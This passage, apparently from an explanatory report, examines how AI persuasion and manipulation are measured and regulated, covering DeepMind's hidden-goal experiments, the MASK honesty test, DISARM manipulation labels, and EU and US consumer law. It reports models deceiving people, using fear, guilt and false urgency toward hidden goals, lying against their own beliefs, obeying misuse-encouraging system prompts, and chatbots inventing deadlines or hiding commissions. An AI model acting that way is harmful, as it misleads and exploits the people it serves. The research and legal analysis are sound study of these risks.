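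A fact-checker would find no false statements in the one-sided sale. Counting manipulative tactics might miss both deceptive sales, depending on whether the $700 drum counts as an appeal to fear. The purchase rates show that both deceptive pitches strongly influenced people, but a very good honest argument could have produced the same rates.

### Checking claims one by one

A fact-check of a conversation usually has four steps:

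1. Split the transcript into separate claims.
2. Set aside opinions and anything else that nobody could check.
3. Look for evidence on each remaining claim and score its accuracy, for example from 0 to 100.
4. Choose a cutoff and count the claims on the wrong side of it as false.

Large persuasion studies produce hundreds of thousands of claims, so researchers use a language model with web search for the third step. In the British political experiments, the model's scores correlated well with those of two professional fact-checkers, but scores can correlate well and still be consistently too high or too low. A checker that scored every claim ten points too high would correlate perfectly with an accurate one but find fewer false claims.

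The share of claims counted as inaccurate also depends on the cutoff. Hackenburg and colleagues counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50, while Costello and colleagues, who studied newer models, counted one as false if it scored below 40. A claim that scores 45 is inaccurate by the first rule but not false by the second, so the two studies' percentages aren't directly comparable.

A percentage also gives every claim the same weight. If a chatbot makes 19 true claims about drum sizes and spin speeds and one false claim about breakdowns, it is 95% accurate, but the false claim may be the one that persuades the customer to buy the plan. Some claims can't be checked, such as the personal histories that the University of Zurich's bots invented on Reddit.

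Paltering passes a fact-check because a checker examines each claim separately, while the deception comes from what the persuader leaves out. Dana's chatbot never told her the total cost of either loan. To catch the omission, a checker would also need a list of the facts a fair adviser would have mentioned. Total cost clearly belongs on the list for a loan, but people would disagree about what belongs on it for a political argument.

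Researchers could instead test what people believe afterwards. Suppose customers who heard the one-sided pitch think 30 in 100 machines need a repair, while those who saw the plain web page think 10 do. If the true figure is 8, the pitch misled its audience even though every sentence in it was true. This test fits Park and colleagues' definition of deception, which depends on whether people end up with false beliefs. The test works only when researchers know the truth and can tell in advance which fact matters.

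A fact-check also can't distinguish a lie from a mistake. Researchers try to do this with a test called MASK, which compares a model's answer when it has a reason to lie with what it appears to believe when asked about the same fact in a neutral setting. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports that Grok 4.20 contradicted its own apparent beliefs on 27% of questions in a modified version of the test, down from 43% for Grok 4. The test counts a lie only if the model's belief is consistent, so a model with no settled view can pass whatever it says. A model that misleads people with true statements can also pass, because those statements match its beliefs.

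### An experiment with 10,101 people

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) both counted tactics and used a control group. They work at Google DeepMind and tested the company's own model, Gemini 3 Pro. They ran nine experiments, on three subjects in each of three countries, with 3,749 participants in the United States, 3,590 in the United Kingdom and 2,762 in India.

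Participants rated their view on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the subject and rated it again. They could then act on their view, sometimes at a small cost to themselves. The American versions worked like this:

- **Policy.** People considered a proposal such as letting the police use live facial recognition in public. Afterwards they could sign a petition and donate part of a $3 bonus to a campaign group.
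- **Investment.** People divided an imaginary $1,000 between a steady fund and a riskier one. They could then ask to see a financial adviser and stake a further $1 on their strategy, which might double, keep or halve it.
- **Supplements.** People chose between two supplements for sleep, digestion or inflammation. One was stronger and the other had fewer or better-known side effects. They could ask to consult a health adviser and give up some of their bonus for a trial supply.

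The researchers randomly divided participants into three groups. For the first, they gave the model a hidden goal, such as promoting the riskier fund, and explicitly told it to pursue that goal with manipulative tactics. For the second, they gave it the hidden goal without telling it to manipulate, and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. Participants in both groups exchanged at least five messages with the model. The third group, the control, read information cards instead.

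The cards were one-sided too. In the investment task, for example, three cards praised the fund the researchers wanted to promote and three criticised the other fund. The experiment therefore measures how much more a conversation persuades than one-sided reading does. Measuring the total effect of the persuasion would require a control group that read balanced information or nothing.

### Counting manipulative tactics

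Akbulut and colleagues counted eight tactics in the policy conversations: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform, maligning an out-group, making people doubt their own perception, and making them doubt the people and institutions around them. A language model checked every reply for these tactics.

The judge found at least one manipulative tactic in 30.3% of replies when the model was explicitly told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had only the hidden goal. The goal was therefore enough to produce some manipulation, even though the model was also told not to deceive. The most common tactics were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and maligning an out-group.

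The share of *conversations* with a manipulative reply is probably much higher. If each of five replies independently had an 8.8% chance of containing a tactic, then

1 − 0.912⁵ ≈ 37%

of conversations would contain at least one. With the explicit instruction, the figure would be about 84%. These are only rough guides, because tactics may cluster in particular conversations and some conversations had more than five replies.

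The reliability of the counts depends on how accurate the judge is. It was right 94.8% of the time on clear examples labelled by outside experts. On harder replies, which an earlier version of the judge had flagged as manipulative, it matched human raters' labels only 57.3% of the time.

The human labels were not a reliable standard either. When experts labelled a small number of the hard replies, their agreement with the judge was 0.15, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The experts' agreement with the ordinary raters was −0.046. Even 0.15 is very low, which suggests that people don't share a clear idea of what separates a strong argument from an appeal to fear. Akbulut and colleagues take the difference between the two scores as a sign that the judge understands the tactics better than laypeople do, and they may be right. The gap between 30.3% and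 8.8% is more reliable than either number, because the same judge read both sets of replies.

Simulated users are a poor substitute for real ones. When a second model played the participant, the rates rose to 64.5% with the explicit instruction and 22.3% with the hidden goal alone. The researchers attribute the increase to differences in how real and simulated people behave. The researchers could also give the model more adversarial instructions when no real person would read its replies.

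The list of eight tactics leaves out some methods that seem to work, including flattery and the selective caveats that best predicted whether Salvi and colleagues' shoppers would choose a sponsored book. In Dana's conversation, a judge might flag the pressure to apply tonight as false urgency but overlook the missing totals that cost her $1,330.

### How to read an odds ratio

Akbulut and colleagues report their main results as odds ratios, which compare the odds of an outcome in two groups. The odds are the number of people who had the outcome divided by the number who did not. This table covers people who began the investment task preferring the fund that the researchers were *not* promoting to them:

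| Group | Switched funds | Did not switch | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction to manipulate | 327 | 175 | 327 / 175 = 1.869 |
| Information cards | 153 | 282 | 153 / 282 = 0.543 |

The odds ratio is 1.869 / 0.543 = 3.44. A ratio of 1 would mean that the conversation and the cards did equally well.

People who talked to the model were about 1.85 times as likely to switch as those who read the cards (65% compared with 35%), although the odds ratio was 3.44. An odds ratio is close to the ratio of probabilities only when the outcome is rare. If 2% of one group and 1% of another had switched, the first group would have been twice as likely to switch, and the odds ratio would have been 2.02.

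### How much the conversations changed

The table below converts the study's counts into percentages. "Switched" covers people who began opposed to the promoted position and crossed the midpoint. "Strengthened" covers people who began neutral or already leaning towards that position and moved at least half of the remaining distance to full agreement.

| Outcome | Cards | Hidden goal | Explicit instruction |
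|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Investment: switched | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Investment: strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Supplements: switched | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Supplements: strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |

On policy and investment, both versions of the model changed more people's minds than the cards did. On supplements, the version with only a hidden goal strengthened fewer people's preferences than the cards did. The version given the explicit instruction did better than the cards only at getting people to switch.

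Actions changed less than beliefs. About 40% of people who talked to the explicitly instructed model signed the petition, compared with 34% of those who read the cards. Donations rose from 12% to 15%, which could be due to chance. In the investment task, the share who staked their extra dollar rose from 52% to 62%. The model had no detectable effect on whether people paid for a trial of a supplement, or on whether they asked to consult an adviser in either task.

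Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the model was most effective on investment and least effective on supplements, but this ranking depends heavily on the cards used as the control. The explicitly instructed model strengthened more people's views on supplements (59%) than on investment (49%). But the supplement cards strengthened 58% of people's views and the investment cards only 17%, so the model's advantage over the cards was 1 percentage point on supplements and 32 points on investment. The researchers acknowledge that the control material may explain part of the difference. The supplement cards looked like reviews from other users, which people may have found more convincing than the analysts' opinions on the investment cards.

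The comparison between countries has a similar problem, because its tests pooled people who had talked to the model with people who had read the cards. Results differed between at least two of the three countries on every measure. Indian participants, for example, were more likely to sign or donate in the policy task, although fewer of them had strengthened their views. But they may have been more willing to donate whether they had talked to the model or read the cards. To find out whether the model's influence differs between countries, researchers would have to compare the conversation with the cards separately in each one.

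### Do the tactics do the persuading?

The policy experiments suggest that extra manipulative tactics do little to make an AI more persuasive. The explicit instruction more than tripled the share of manipulative replies, but the groups with and without it did not differ significantly in how many people changed their views, signed or donated. Among people who started on the other side, 49% switched with the instruction and 46% without it, though the margin of error allows for a benefit of up to about 9 percentage points.

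In the other tasks, the instruction sometimes made the model more persuasive. It raised the share of people who strengthened their choice of fund from 42% to 49%, and the share who switched supplements from 41% to 55%. It isn't clear that the tactics were responsible, because the researchers counted them only in the policy conversations. The model without the instruction was told not to deceive, so the two versions differed in more than their tactics.

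In the supplement task, the hidden-goal model may also have been worse at conversation. Participants found it repetitive and rated its knowledge at 2.78 out of 5, compared with 3.32 for the explicitly instructed model and more than 4 for both versions in the other tasks. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that Gemini's safeguards on health topics made it stick closely to the information in its instructions.

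The researchers also checked whether conversations that contained a particular tactic were more likely to change people's minds. People were more likely to adopt the model's view in conversations where it made them doubt their environment or maligned an out-group, and less likely to in those where it appealed to fear or guilt.

This doesn't show that guilt backfires, because a model may appeal to guilt only after its other arguments have failed. Stubborn people would then hear more appeals to guilt and still not change their minds. The researchers also tested many combinations of tactics and outcomes without correcting for the number of tests, so some of the links are probably due to chance. An experiment that randomly assigned individual tactics would give a clearer answer.

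### What invented products can show about harm

The funds, supplements and campaign groups did not exist, so participants could not draw on earlier knowledge and had less protection than most shoppers have. In the policy task, the researchers also kept participants from looking up the campaign groups by barring them from leaving the browser window.

It also means that nobody could make a clearly harmful choice. The steady and risky funds each suit some investors, and the researchers randomly chose which one the model promoted. A shift into the risky fund may have been bad for a cautious retiree but might have been good for a young saver. The study counted both as successes for the persuader.

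The researchers reasonably argue that causing real harm in an experiment would be unethical, so they used small stakes and treated changes in belief and behaviour as a proxy for harmful outcomes. Afterwards, every participant saw a video that explained the study and had to pass a quiz about it. The stakes may still be too low to show how people behave with their savings, since someone who risks a $1 bonus on a chatbot's advice might ask a relative before risking $10,000.

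A change of mind may also result from legitimate persuasion. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because a participant may have responded to a good argument and ignored the fearmongering beside it. Participants in the investment conversations may also have learned something, because they could ask questions that the cards didn't answer. The study has no group in which the model argued honestly for one side and disclosed its goal. If such a model had changed as many minds, the hidden goal and the tactics would have added no influence, though they would still have wronged people.

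Sabour and colleagues partly addressed this problem by including options that were clearly worse for the person. Researchers can also tell people about the AI's hidden goal and see whether they still value the advice, which avoids the problems with waiting for regret.

### Labels during the conversation

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, disclosed an AI agent's hidden goal both during and after the conversation. They asked 488 Americans to seek advice from the agent, which ran on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and had a harmful goal, such as steering someone with a question about money towards risky decisions. Each participant sent it at least seven messages. For 238 participants, the researchers added an interface called DISARM, which labelled manipulation as it happened.

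The labels began after the chatbot's third reply, when a notice warned that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a tag under each manipulative reply labeled the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Participants could click on a reply to see the manipulative phrase, how it might affect them, and the hidden goal it might serve. A summary showed how many replies had been manipulative so far.

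Without the labels, people moved an average of 15.3 points out of 100 towards the belief the agent was promoting. With the labels, they moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. Both groups became about 11 points more confident in their beliefs.

After the conversation, participants rated the advice from 1 to 7. The researchers then told them the agent's goal and that it had used manipulation, and asked them to rate the advice again.

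| Rating of the advice | No labels: before | No labels: after | Labels: before | Labels: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 4.91 | 3.93 | 3.76 | 3.15 |
| Well-rounded | 4.54 | 3.66 | 3.20 | 2.73 |
| Biased | 4.30 | 5.28 | 5.55 | 5.85 |
| Helpful | 4.74 | 4.09 | 3.70 | 3.29 |
| Plan to act on it | 4.24 | 3.63 | 3.23 | 2.81 |

People who saw no labels rated the advice lower once they knew the goal, so their earlier ratings had depended partly on not knowing it. But late disclosure did not have the same effect as early disclosure. Even after learning everything, they were more willing to act on the advice (3.63) than the labelled group had been before the reveal (3.23). The researchers did not measure the belief again, so it is unclear how much of the 15.3-point shift remained.

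The 78% figure comes from fairly favourable conditions. Smith and colleagues used the eight topics on which an earlier experiment had found the largest shifts, so the labels had more influence to prevent. They also tested the whole interface at once, so the single warning notice might account for much of the effect. People told that an agent was manipulating them may also have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

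All the agents in the experiment had harmful goals, so it can't show how the labels would affect people's responses to good advice. If a mistaken label made people reject an honest warning about debt, the interface would itself cause harm. By the end, the labelled group's confidence that AI assistants in general have their users' interests in mind had also fallen by 0.43 points, compared with 0.06 in the other group.

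Even with the labels, people confronted the agent about its motives in only 4.6% of their messages. They disputed the content of its advice in 28.4% and offered no resistance in 40.5%. People who resisted less tended to move further towards the agent's view, though they may have been more inclined to agree with it from the start.

### Would labels work if nobody knew the goal?

The DISARM labels depended on information that users and regulators would not normally have. Before each reply, the agent wrote a plan that named any tactic it was about to use and any hidden goal. The interface took its labels from this plan, so it did not have to detect the tactics or goals itself.

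A company that secretly earned commission from a lender would have no reason to publish such a plan. A plan might not even exist if a chatbot had learned from its training to steer people, without anyone instructing it to.

Smith and colleagues tried to produce the labels from the conversation text alone. Two of them labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately, with scores between 0.352 and 0.486 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An AI classifier's agreement with them was between 0.010 and 0.106, barely better than chance, so the team abandoned the attempt.

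This result is much worse than the 94.8% accuracy of Akbulut and colleagues' judge, but that judge was assessing clear examples. Labels may also be least useful when manipulation is obvious. In interviews before the main experiment, people often recognised on their own that the first version of Smith and colleagues' agent was manipulative, so they had little reason to read the labels. The researchers made the agent subtler for the main experiment.

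Some partial labels don't require guessing the chatbot's goal. A law or an app store could make companies disclose commissions and sales instructions, and the interface could display them. An outside tester could also ask the chatbot the same question many times, vary which lender paid the commission, and check whether the recommendation changed to favor that lender. This would reveal the bias without anyone reading the chatbot's plans, but the tester would need access to its settings.

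### What developers count as dangerous

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2025). The framework defines these levels for several kinds of risk, as points at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless the company adds protections (Google DeepMind, 2026). A model reaches the level for harmful manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", and this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale.

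A lower "alert threshold" is meant to warn the company that a model may reach the critical level before its next assessment. If a model reached that level, the company would have to add safeguards and make a documented case that the remaining risk was acceptable before releasing it to the public.

The April 2026 version of the framework also introduced lower levels for significant but not severe harm. These cover weapons of mass destruction and the risk that a model escapes human control, but not manipulation. A chatbot that cost many borrowers $1,330 each might therefore fall below every level, depending on what Google DeepMind counts as severe. The company calls the manipulation level exploratory and says its risk assessments often involve some subjective judgement.

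Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a test of the model on 610 people in the United Kingdom, using an early version of Akbulut and colleagues' method. Gemini 3 Pro influenced people more than information cards did on most measures. It used manipulative tactics more often than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but was not significantly more effective. The company concluded that the results did not come near the alert threshold.

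The report doesn't say what result would have reached the threshold, so a reader can't tell whether an odds ratio of 3.44 would count as "substantially" changing behaviour, or whether the company would need evidence of large losses. The test measured opinions on a topic and willingness to sign a petition or donate, but included no financial decisions. Akbulut and colleagues later found that the same model did best against the cards on investment, with much higher odds ratios for changes of view.

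The assessment gives no figure for false claims either, although Gemini 3 Pro made them very often when Costello and colleagues told it to mislead people. Google DeepMind based its decision mainly on how effectively the model changed minds, and false claims may make little difference to that.

xAI's test for harmful manipulation involves no human participants. In a game called MakeMeSay, one model has to trick another into saying a secret codeword within 15 turns, without saying it first or letting the other model guess it. Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games against a version of Grok 3 Mini, compared with 13% for Grok 4. xAI concludes that the model's persuasive abilities pose no significant risk, since it did badly at a particularly simple task. The system card gives no score that would have led to a different conclusion.

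A model's failure to trick another model into saying a word is weak evidence about whether it could persuade a person to take out a loan. Another result in the same system card seems more relevant, because an operator who wants a chatbot to pursue a hidden goal would normally put that goal in the system prompt. In simulated tasks where the system prompt encouraged misuse, Grok 4.20 complied 32% of the time, up from 20% for Grok 4.1. xAI attributes the increase to the newer model's better instruction-following.

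## When does the law treat such persuasion as deceptive or harmful?

Consumer law in the European Union and the United States treats a sales pitch as deceptive if it is likely to mislead an ordinary customer about something that matters to their decision. This is true even if the seller did not mean to mislead anyone and the customer lost no money. The EU's ban on manipulation by AI covers far fewer cases, because it applies only when significant harm results or is reasonably likely. Political persuasion falls mostly outside these laws.

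Suppose Nora needs a laptop for an engineering course and asks the AI assistant on a price-comparison site for advice. It recommends a €900 model and says the price will rise by €150 at midnight, though the seller has planned no increase. The seller pays the site €60 per sale, which the assistant doesn't mention. Nora buys the laptop that evening. When the course starts two months later, she finds that it can't run the required software. EU law usually lets customers cancel an online purchase within 14 days, but that period has passed, so she resells the laptop for €500 and loses €400.

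The table applies five legal tests to this sale, as if it had happened in both the EU and California.

| Legal test | Who usually has to prove it | What they have to prove | Does it cover Nora's purchase? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | A national regulator | A manipulative or deceptive technique, a distorted decision and significant harm | Probably not, because the loss is modest |
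| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | A consumer authority or the customer | That the practice was likely to change an average consumer's decision, or is on a list of banned practices | Yes |
| US deception test | The Federal Trade Commission | A claim or omission likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something material | Yes |
| US unfairness test | The Federal Trade Commission | Substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh | Yes, if enough customers lost money |
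| California's bot law | Usually a public prosecutor | Intent to mislead someone about dealing with a bot, in order to deceive her and win a sale or a vote | No, because the site says its assistant is an AI |

### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act has applied since February 2025. FPF's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, explains its conditions using the European Commission's guidelines. A regulator would have to establish all of the following:

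1. Someone has put the AI system on the market or into use. The comparison site clearly has.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The invented deadline is a deceptive technique.
3. The technique appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, and she decides something she otherwise would not have. It would help if Nora had told the assistant that she planned to check the software requirements in the morning.
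4. The decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.
5. There is a plausible causal link between the technique, the decision and the harm.

The case would probably not meet the fourth condition. Under the guidelines, whether harm is significant depends on how severe, widespread and reversible it is, how it accumulates, and how vulnerable the people affected are. But according to FPF, the effects on individuals must be significant in each case. Losing €400 on a laptop is unlikely to qualify, whereas losing one's savings to a fake investment site could.

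Despite the word "purposefully", the ban doesn't require the company to have intended any manipulation. The guidelines exclude misleading output caused by hallucination if the provider has warned users that this can happen. This exception could be very broad, since chatbots commonly carry a notice that they make mistakes. But if the assistant invents deadlines mainly when it is selling, that looks more like deception than error. The European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) explains that the guidelines are non-binding and that the EU's Court of Justice has the final say.

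A related provision, Article 5(1)(b), bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. One example in the guidelines is a system that targets older people with deceptive offers. Loneliness is not on the list, so a companion app that exploits it would have to fall under Article 5(1)(a). Both provisions require significant harm.

### What an average consumer would do

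The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 covers sales to consumers whether or not AI is involved. The test is generally whether a practice is likely to change the decision of an average consumer, meaning someone reasonably well-informed, observant and careful. A regulator doesn't have to show that anyone's decision actually changed.

Nora's deadline is even easier to judge. The directive's list of practices that are always unfair includes falsely claiming that an offer will end very soon in order to rush the customer. A court can also require the trader to provide evidence for its factual claims, so the site might have to show that somebody had planned a price rise. The hidden commission is less clear-cut. It counts as a misleading omission if average consumers needed to know about it and would probably have decided differently had they known.

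As FPF points out, judging a pitch by its effect on the average consumer works poorly when a chatbot adapts it to one person. Most borrowers would ignore the remark about hiding payments from a husband, but Dana had just confided in the chatbot about her husband. The directive allows the test to use the average member of a vulnerable group instead, but that may still not describe Dana.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

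On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the directive with a regulation. The proposed *Digital Fairness Act* (European Commission, 2026) would keep the directive's substance, including its list of banned practices, and add rules for digital markets. It is not yet law. The European Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions, and the rules would apply 12 months after entering into force (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026).

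Article 10 of the proposal would ban traders from running an online interface that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. A chatbot window is presumably an interface, but courts might have to decide whether the ban covers the sentences the chatbot generates.

Article 26, which covers AI agents that can conclude contracts for consumers, comes closer to addressing Nora's hidden commission. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) explains that a provider paid for proposing a contract would have to disclose the payment and get the consumer's confirmation, even if she had authorised the agent to buy without asking. Nora's assistant only recommended a laptop and left her to pay, so it may fall outside this rule. That would be odd, because a commission can bias a recommendation as easily as a purchase.

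Article 26 would not cover Dana's loan either, because it excludes financial services. Lending law in the EU and the United States requires lenders to state the total cost before the borrower signs. Dana would therefore see the total cost of the expensive loan, but not of the cheaper one the chatbot had steered her away from.

Disclosure may not change many decisions. In Salvi and colleagues' book-buying experiment, more than half of people still chose a sponsored book despite a warning and "Sponsored" labels. Also requiring confirmation might help more, since the buyer would have to stop and think about the payment.

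The proposal would also count continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision", as Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*. Consumer law could then apply when a companion app makes a user feel guilty for saying goodbye, even if the user pays nothing extra. They also welcome the proposal's recognition that personal circumstances, as well as age or disability, can make someone vulnerable. They leave open whether it protects consumers well enough when AI agents are involved.

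### The code for general-purpose models

The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, which developers can use to show they comply with the AI Act. It lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most powerful models should assess, along with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. On manipulation, the code mainly covers models that could distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

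A few hundred misleading laptop sales would be far below that level. Akbulut and colleagues observe that the code, like the AI Act, defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. Under the code, a developer should also manage risks across its model's uses, but a customer like Nora gets no claim against anyone. Meta, whose "Big sis Billie" persona told a man it was real, declined to sign the code in 2025.

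### Deception and unfairness in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive and unfair practices. Under its 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if a claim or omission is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their decisions. The FTC doesn't have to prove intent or an actual loss.

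Nora's deadline easily meets this test, because a false warning of a price rise gives a reasonable customer a reason to buy at once. The commission probably meets it too. In 2020 the FTC settled with LendEDU, a website that compared student loans, after alleging that it sold places in its supposedly objective rankings. A chatbot that secretly favours paying companies does much the same in conversation.

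The unfairness test requires a substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The site's operator might argue that Nora could have avoided her loss by checking the software requirements. The FTC could reply that the false deadline discouraged her from checking. A false deadline also has no obvious benefit that could outweigh her loss.

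Unfairness doesn't require a false belief, so in principle it could cover a companion app that uses guilt to keep people talking. But under the FTC's 1980 policy statement, emotional harm alone will not ordinarily make a practice unfair. The agency would have a stronger case if it showed that users lost money or became ill.

California's bot law, passed in 2018, makes it illegal to use a bot with the intent to mislead someone about its artificial identity, in order to deceive them about the content of the communication and influence a purchase or a vote. Anyone who discloses the bot is not liable under this law. It could therefore apply to a bot that poses as a fellow voter and lies about a candidate, but not to an openly artificial shopping assistant that gives a false deadline. Ordinary consumer law would still apply to that assistant.

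### Enforcement and new state laws

The FTC has recently brought deception cases against companies that sell AI services. According to *FTC Returns More Than $15.8 Million to Consumers* (2026), the agency is refunding customers of Cleo AI, a cash-advance app that it accused of misleading people about how much money they could get and when. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring three firms to pay a total of $930,000 over false claims about an AI marketing service. Both cases concerned companies' claims about their own services, so they are weak evidence of how the agency would treat a falsehood that a chatbot invented in conversation.

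The FTC has confirmed that it is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers (Bot Mutiny, *FTC Confirms Investigation Into OpenAI, Anthropic and Other AI Companies*, 2026). Several states have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT harms children and deceives adults (International Business Times, *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits From Multiple States Over Claims ChatGPT Harms Children*, 2026). Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop the company from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing models without outside guardrails (Law360, *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*).

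Companion apps have faced the most legal pressure. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) lists settlements in five wrongful-death cases, a €5 million Italian privacy fine against the companion app Replika, and a 67-page complaint to the FTC, all within 14 months. Settlements compensate families without a ruling on which methods of persuasion are illegal.

New state laws mostly concern particular kinds of chatbot:

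- California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companion chatbots to disclose that they are artificial if a reasonable person could be misled. Injured users can sue without waiting for a regulator. It excludes bots used only for customer service.
- New York requires AI companions to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a human.
- Maine passed a law in 2025 against using chatbots in trade in a way that could lead a reasonable consumer to think she is dealing with a person, unless the business discloses otherwise.
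- Utah requires mental health chatbots to label advertisements and disclose any deal to promote another company's product. This is close to what Nora needed, but it applies only to mental health.

Under a proposed FTC policy statement, companies that "alter or steer" their models' outputs to comply with state AI laws may be deceiving consumers (Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*). PYMNTS's *FTC Proposal Puts AI Developers at Center of State-Federal Regulatory Conflict* (2026) describes the concern as modifications that companies don't disclose. The proposal is aimed at state regulation rather than sales, but the same reasoning seems to apply to companies that secretly steer answers to earn a commission.

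### Small losses and true statements

Suppose the comparison site earns €600,000 in commission by misleading 10,000 customers, who lose €400 each, or €4 million in total. Few of them would go to court over €400. If regulators caught one such scheme in ten and took back only the commission, the expected cost to the site would be €60,000, and the scheme would still be profitable. A fine would have to be about ten times the commission to remove the profit.

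The American unfairness test can cover losses like these, because the FTC counts a small harm to many people as substantial. The AI Act is less suited to them if it requires each person's harm to be significant. Akbulut and colleagues warn that minor harms to individuals can add up to a large harm to society.

Misleading someone with true statements is illegal under both EU and US law. The EU directive covers factually correct information if its overall presentation deceives, and the FTC judges the overall impression that a message leaves. Such deception is harder to prove with a chatbot than with a television advertisement. A regulator can show the advertisement to a sample of viewers and ask what they believed afterwards, but a chatbot gives each customer a different pitch. To find a pattern of omissions, the regulator would need many conversation logs, which the company holds.

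### Political speech

The FTC Act and the EU directive regulate commerce, so a chatbot that lies to Ines about a mayoral candidate's record breaks neither. American law also protects much false political speech. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military honours, and most of the justices agreed that falsehood alone does not remove constitutional protection.

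Lies about how to vote are easier to ban. In 2018 the Court indicated that states may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. A state could therefore punish someone who used a chatbot to tell Ines that the polls close two hours earlier than they do, although a lie about the hospital could affect her vote as much.

Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output counts as protected speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in the Florida case over a 14-year-old's suicide declined to hold that it does, but the case was still at an early stage.

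The AI Act's ban extends beyond commerce, and the guidelines suggest it could cover unlabelled deepfakes on matters of public interest. But the guidelines list physical, psychological and financial harms, and a vote cast on false information doesn't fit well into any of these categories. FPF notes that political targeting could affect citizens significantly without causing significant harm in this sense.

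### Who is responsible?

Nora's sale involved a developer that built the model, a site that operated the assistant and a seller that paid the commission. The site is the easiest to hold responsible, because its assistant spoke to her and it profited from the sale. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom the chatbot had misinformed about fares.

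Under the AI Act, the developer may share responsibility. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices* calls for companies that provide general-purpose chatbots to build in safeguards against foreseeable manipulation, and for businesses that use the chatbots not to bypass those safeguards. Most of the blame would fall on the site if it had ordered the assistant to invent deadlines. The developer would bear more of it if the site had asked only for sales and the model began inventing deadlines by itself, particularly if the developer's own tests had shown this behavior.

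The seller may not know about the false deadline, even though the commission it paid gave the site a reason to sell aggressively. The proposed Digital Fairness Act would require brands to ensure that the influencers they pay follow the advertising rules. A similar duty for businesses that pay for sales made through chatbots would give them a reason to check what the chatbots tell customers.

### Should the law require serious harm?

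One reason to require serious harm is that people disagree about what manipulation is. When Akbulut and colleagues asked experts and ordinary raters to label difficult replies, the two groups agreed no more often than chance. If the law banned manipulative methods regardless of harm, companies could hardly predict which emotional appeals were illegal. This uncertainty matters more under the AI Act than in most consumer cases, because the Act covers far more than sales and breaching its ban can cost a company up to 7% of worldwide turnover.

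A harm requirement can also allow methods that help people. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* lists the guidelines' examples of systems unlikely to cause significant harm, including one that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. The ban therefore depends heavily on outcomes, since a subliminal message bypasses a smoker's reasoning even when its purpose is good.

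Regulators who try to restrict ordinary persuasion may also lose political support. In 1978 the FTC proposed limits on advertising sugary food to children. The *Washington Post* mocked the agency as a "national nanny", and Congress cut back its powers, according to Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026).

The first argument for banning deceptive methods is that harm is hard to prove. A regulator can read the false odds that Maya's chatbot gave its investors, but may never learn what each investor would have done without them. Akbulut and colleagues add that developers can measure a model's methods before release, when it has not yet harmed anyone.

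Campaigners want the law to go further. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, called for a ban on fake scarcity and emotionally manipulative framing, and for consumer law to cover more than immediate financial loss. The DSA Observatory has published a similar argument for banning manipulative and deceptive design outright. DIGITALEUROPE (2025), which represents technology companies, opposed a new act, arguing that existing law already covers false urgency and manipulative design. The false deadline in Nora's case was illegal long before chatbots existed, which partly supports the industry's view. But existing law has no specific rule requiring an AI agent to disclose its commission before it buys.

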